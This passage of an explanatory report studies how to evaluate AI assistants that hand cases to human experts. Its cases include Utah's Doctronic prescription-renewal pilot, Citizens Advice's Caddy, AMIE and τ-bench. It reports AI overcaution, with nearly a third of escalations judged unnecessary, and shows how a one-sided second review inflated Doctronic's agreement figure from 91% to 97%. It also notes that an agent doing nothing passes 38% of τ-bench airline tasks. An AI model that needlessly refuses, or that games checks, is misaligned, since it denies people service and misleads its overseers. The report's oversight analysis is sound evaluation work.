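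To find out why g is low, the operator has to count replies and usable answers separately. If few deferred questions get any reply, the experts are too few or too busy. If most get a reply but few get a usable answer, as probably happened with ASHABot, the more likely cause is the quorum or unclear questions. The operator also has to decide what counts as usable, because an expert can verify an "I don't know", as CataractBot's experts sometimes did.

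Average waiting times are misleading if they leave out the questions that nobody answered. If experts answer two of ten deferred questions after an hour and never answer the other eight, the average wait is only one hour. A better measure is the share of all deferred questions answered by a deadline, such as the end of the day, or ten minutes if a patient is in the room.

Whoever judges correctness should not have written the answer or know whether it came from a person or the software. Two judges are better than one because doctors disagree, and how often they disagree limits what anyone can expect of the assistant.

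The last thing to measure is whether the asker used the answer. Most services rely on "helpful" votes, which people cast before they know whether the advice was right. Votes also cover only the answers that people received. In ASHABot's trial, only about 81% of clinical questions would have got a helpful answer even if every consensus answer was helpful and so were 95.7% of all automatic answers, as the votes suggested. Phoning a small random sample of askers a few days later would reveal more, because the caller could ask whether the answer arrived, whether the person had already acted by then, and what they did.

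### Checking answers that nobody deferred

In a relay, experts see only the deferred questions, so their work can reveal over-escalation but not under-escalation. To detect under-escalation, the operator also has to send them a random sample of the answers that the assistant gave by itself.

A small sample can detect common errors, but ruling out rare ones takes a large sample. If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen answers, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong takes about 300 answers without a single error. A clinic that checks 20 a week would need 15 weeks, and would have to start again if it changed the model in the meantime.

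The clinic can check a larger share of the answers where mistakes are dangerous, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose a tenth of the answers concern doses, and reviewers check 50 of those and 50 of the others. They find three wrong answers about doses (6%) and one among the others (2%). In total, 4% of the checked answers are wrong, but the estimate for all answers is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.4%.

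### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, is a useful test because physicians reviewed both the decisions the AI made and the ones it escalated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

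In Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot, the chatbot transfers the patient to a doctor if a request needs more attention, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the first phase, a physician also approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Under its agreement, Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision.

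TechTarget reports state data for the first five months, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. If "overcautious" means that the physician would have renewed, multiplying these figures gives each outcome's share of all cases.

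| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| AI escalated | 8.7% | 19.3% | 28% |
| Total | 74.2% | 25.8% | 100% |

The AI and the physicians agreed on about 85% of cases (65.5% renewed and 19.3% escalated). A program that recommended renewal for everybody would have agreed with the physicians on 74%, so the AI's judgement added about 11 points. The AI escalated three-quarters of the cases in which the physician wanted more information than it had gathered (19.3% of all cases, out of 25.8%). It also escalated about 12% of the cases that the physician would have renewed.

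If physicians had reviewed only the escalations, they would have learned that nearly a third were unnecessary, but nothing about the 6.5% that the AI should have escalated. The obvious response would have been to make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies should treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and that the agreements leave a company nothing to gain by escalating less. That may be hard to guarantee. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients pay $4 per renewal and can get a free video visit with a physician if the AI doesn't clear their request. Once physicians stop approving each renewal, an escalation will presumably cost the company more than a renewal.

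### How 91% became 97%

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had not approved. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% as its rate of agreement with doctors.

The second opinion could only raise the figure, because nobody took a second look at the 91% of renewals that the first physician had approved. The second physician overruled the first on 6% of all renewals. If the two apply the same standard and don't influence each other, the second would also have objected to some that the first approved, amounting to another 6% of all renewals. Both physicians would then approve 85% of the AI's renewals, disagree on 12%, and both object to 3%.

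The choice between these counts could decide whether a system passes. For a separate group of pilots, in which AI recommends new treatments, the state requires at least 95% agreement before it reduces physician review. That rule doesn't apply to Doctronic's pilot, but if it did, the renewals would fail on the first physician's verdict (91%) and pass on the more generous count (97%).

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as with each other. That fits the estimate above that two physicians would agree on 88% of the renewals. The result shows that the AI's recommendations are about as acceptable as a colleague's, given the same information. However, the physicians were Doctronic's own, and automation bias may have raised their agreement with the AI if they saw its recommendation before deciding.

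### Requests that never became decisions

The AI completed far fewer renewals than one would expect from the 72% figure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published it on 22 October. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or under 26%.

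The two figures probably count different things. Under the agreement, a request can end without a renewal or an escalation. If the software can't identify the patient or read the label, it tells the patient it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. Other patients may have given up, or asked for a medicine that isn't among the 190 or so on the list. A request that ends this way may never enter the monthly comparison between the AI and the physicians, even though it is a failure for the patient. Operators should therefore publish the number of people who started as well as the number of decisions.

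In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic rated the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. Doctronic reports no adverse events. The agreement requires it to report bad health outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", so a patient who falls ill and sees another doctor may not be counted. The state is now reviewing the company's figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

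### What the medical board objected to

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical histories have often changed when he sees them after six months.

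The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician still reviews every renewal, that the AI must ask about the things the board listed, and that patients must see a physician regularly. Both sides have a point, but the agreement rates can't settle the dispute, because the reviewing physicians base their decisions on the information the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new heart condition, the AI recommends a renewal, the physician approves it, and the case counts as agreement.

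Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, raise a similar objection: public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, and compares the benefits with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since many clinicians renew without seeing the patient. But the state could test whether access would change decisions by giving a physician the full record for a random sample of renewals and counting how many decisions change.

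### How much checking continues

The Utah pilots reduce physician review in stages.

| Pilot | Checked before the prescription goes out | Checked soon afterwards | Checked from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, refills | First 250 in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | Random sample |
| August AI, refills | First 250 | Next 1,000 | At least 5% in each class of medicine |
| Nolla Health, acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10%, monthly |

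The August figures come from Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* and the Nolla figures from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second stage as a review of a 10% sample, while the state's letter to the board and Nonalgorithmic describe it as a review of every case afterward.

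The state originally let Doctronic advance after 250 prescriptions in total, and now requires 250 in each group of medicines. This is an improvement, since good results with cholesterol drugs are weak evidence about thyroid drugs, but it slows the pilot. If only completed renewals count, of which there were fewer than 600, at most two groups can have reached 250 by September.

Even 250 reviews are too few to reliably catch a rare, serious mistake. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, physicians have a 78% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250, and a 29% chance of seeing none in all 1,250. This is why the later sampling and independent scrutiny matter. Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who criticised the pilot's accountability rules, also objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous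 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started one.

None of these checks measures whether patients are better off. Doctronic's case for the pilot is that people miss doses because renewing a prescription is a nuisance. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Pharmacy records could show whether patients who use the service go without their medicine for fewer days than similar patients who don't use it.

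### Caddy and the value of a control group

The best evidence of benefit comes from Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people in England and Wales with problems such as debt, welfare benefits and housing. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard for them. With the Caddy software, an adviser enters the question and the software drafts an answer from approved sources. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. The adviser then passes the answer on in their own words, so clients always deal with a person.

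The government and the charity tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns the tool by chance so that other differences between the groups should even out. *Caddy*, a summary from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its partners, gives the initial results. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revision, and an approved answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in giving advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' issues.

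Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a four-to-six-week pilot of Caddy in six local offices, where response times fell from ten minutes to four. Relays in India took hours or days. Caddy was probably faster in large part because its supervisors were on duty and already answered these questions as part of their job.

The resolution rate is the most valuable of these results because it concerns the client, but it is hard to interpret without the absolute rates, which the government's summary omits. A rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% would both be 1.5-fold increases. The 80% figure measures supervisors' approval, although Stanford's account presents it as accuracy. A hurried supervisor can approve a wrong draft, and a careful one can reword a correct draft. To measure accuracy, the charity would need a second supervisor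 to judge a sample of the approved answers without knowing the first supervisor's verdict.

*Building Caddy* (2025), from SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities, lists reducing demands on supervisors among Caddy's aims. But supervisors still have to read every draft, and some advisers complained of waiting for approval in low-risk cases. The team is considering letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves. Those advisers would no longer have to wait, but one draft in five needed revision, and they would have to spot which ones themselves. A trial could allow self-approval for a random half of the low-risk questions and have a supervisor check a sample from both halves afterwards.

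A relay could run the same kind of trial. For each question the assistant can't answer, the operator would randomly either send it to the experts or give the asker "I don't know" and a supervisor's phone number. The operator would then compare how many askers in each group had a correct answer by the end of the next day. If 50% do with the phone number and 65% with the relay, the trial would need about 167 questions per group, or 334 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. ASHABot's trial had 264 unanswered questions in all, so a slightly longer trial would have been enough.

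### Guardrailed AMIE

A trial can also judge the joint decision of the software and the supervising expert. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. The chatbot writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and leaves the decision to a primary care physician, who reviews the file later and remains accountable.

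The study ran 60 scenarios as a simulated clinical exam by text chat. It compared the chatbot with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, both working under the same restriction as the chatbot. Supervising physicians reviewed the cases from all three. In blinded comparisons, the chatbot did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after supervision were also better for the chatbot's cases.

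The restriction favoured the software, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well clinicians perform. Supervision took less time than a full consultation by a physician, but that comparison used consultations from earlier work, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. The exam was also simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether patients get worse while they wait for the physician to open the file.

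### Benchmarks that include a transfer to a person

Before a service goes live, developers can test whether an agent hands over the right cases. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer service agent for an airline or a shop, and another model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools to look up and change bookings or orders. Another tool transfers the customer to a human, which the policy allows only for requests the agent can't handle.

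The benchmark scores each task mainly by comparing the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. A transfer leaves the database unchanged, so it fails if the customer was entitled to a change and passes if no change was due, whether or not the customer needed a person. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that immediately transferred every customer would presumably do about as well.

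A test of the fallback itself would label each task in advance as needing a person or not, and report both kinds of error, as the Utah table does. It should also repeat each task, as τ-bench does to measure whether an agent succeeds every time. If an agent correctly transfers a dangerous request 90% of the time, and each try is independent, it has a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row.
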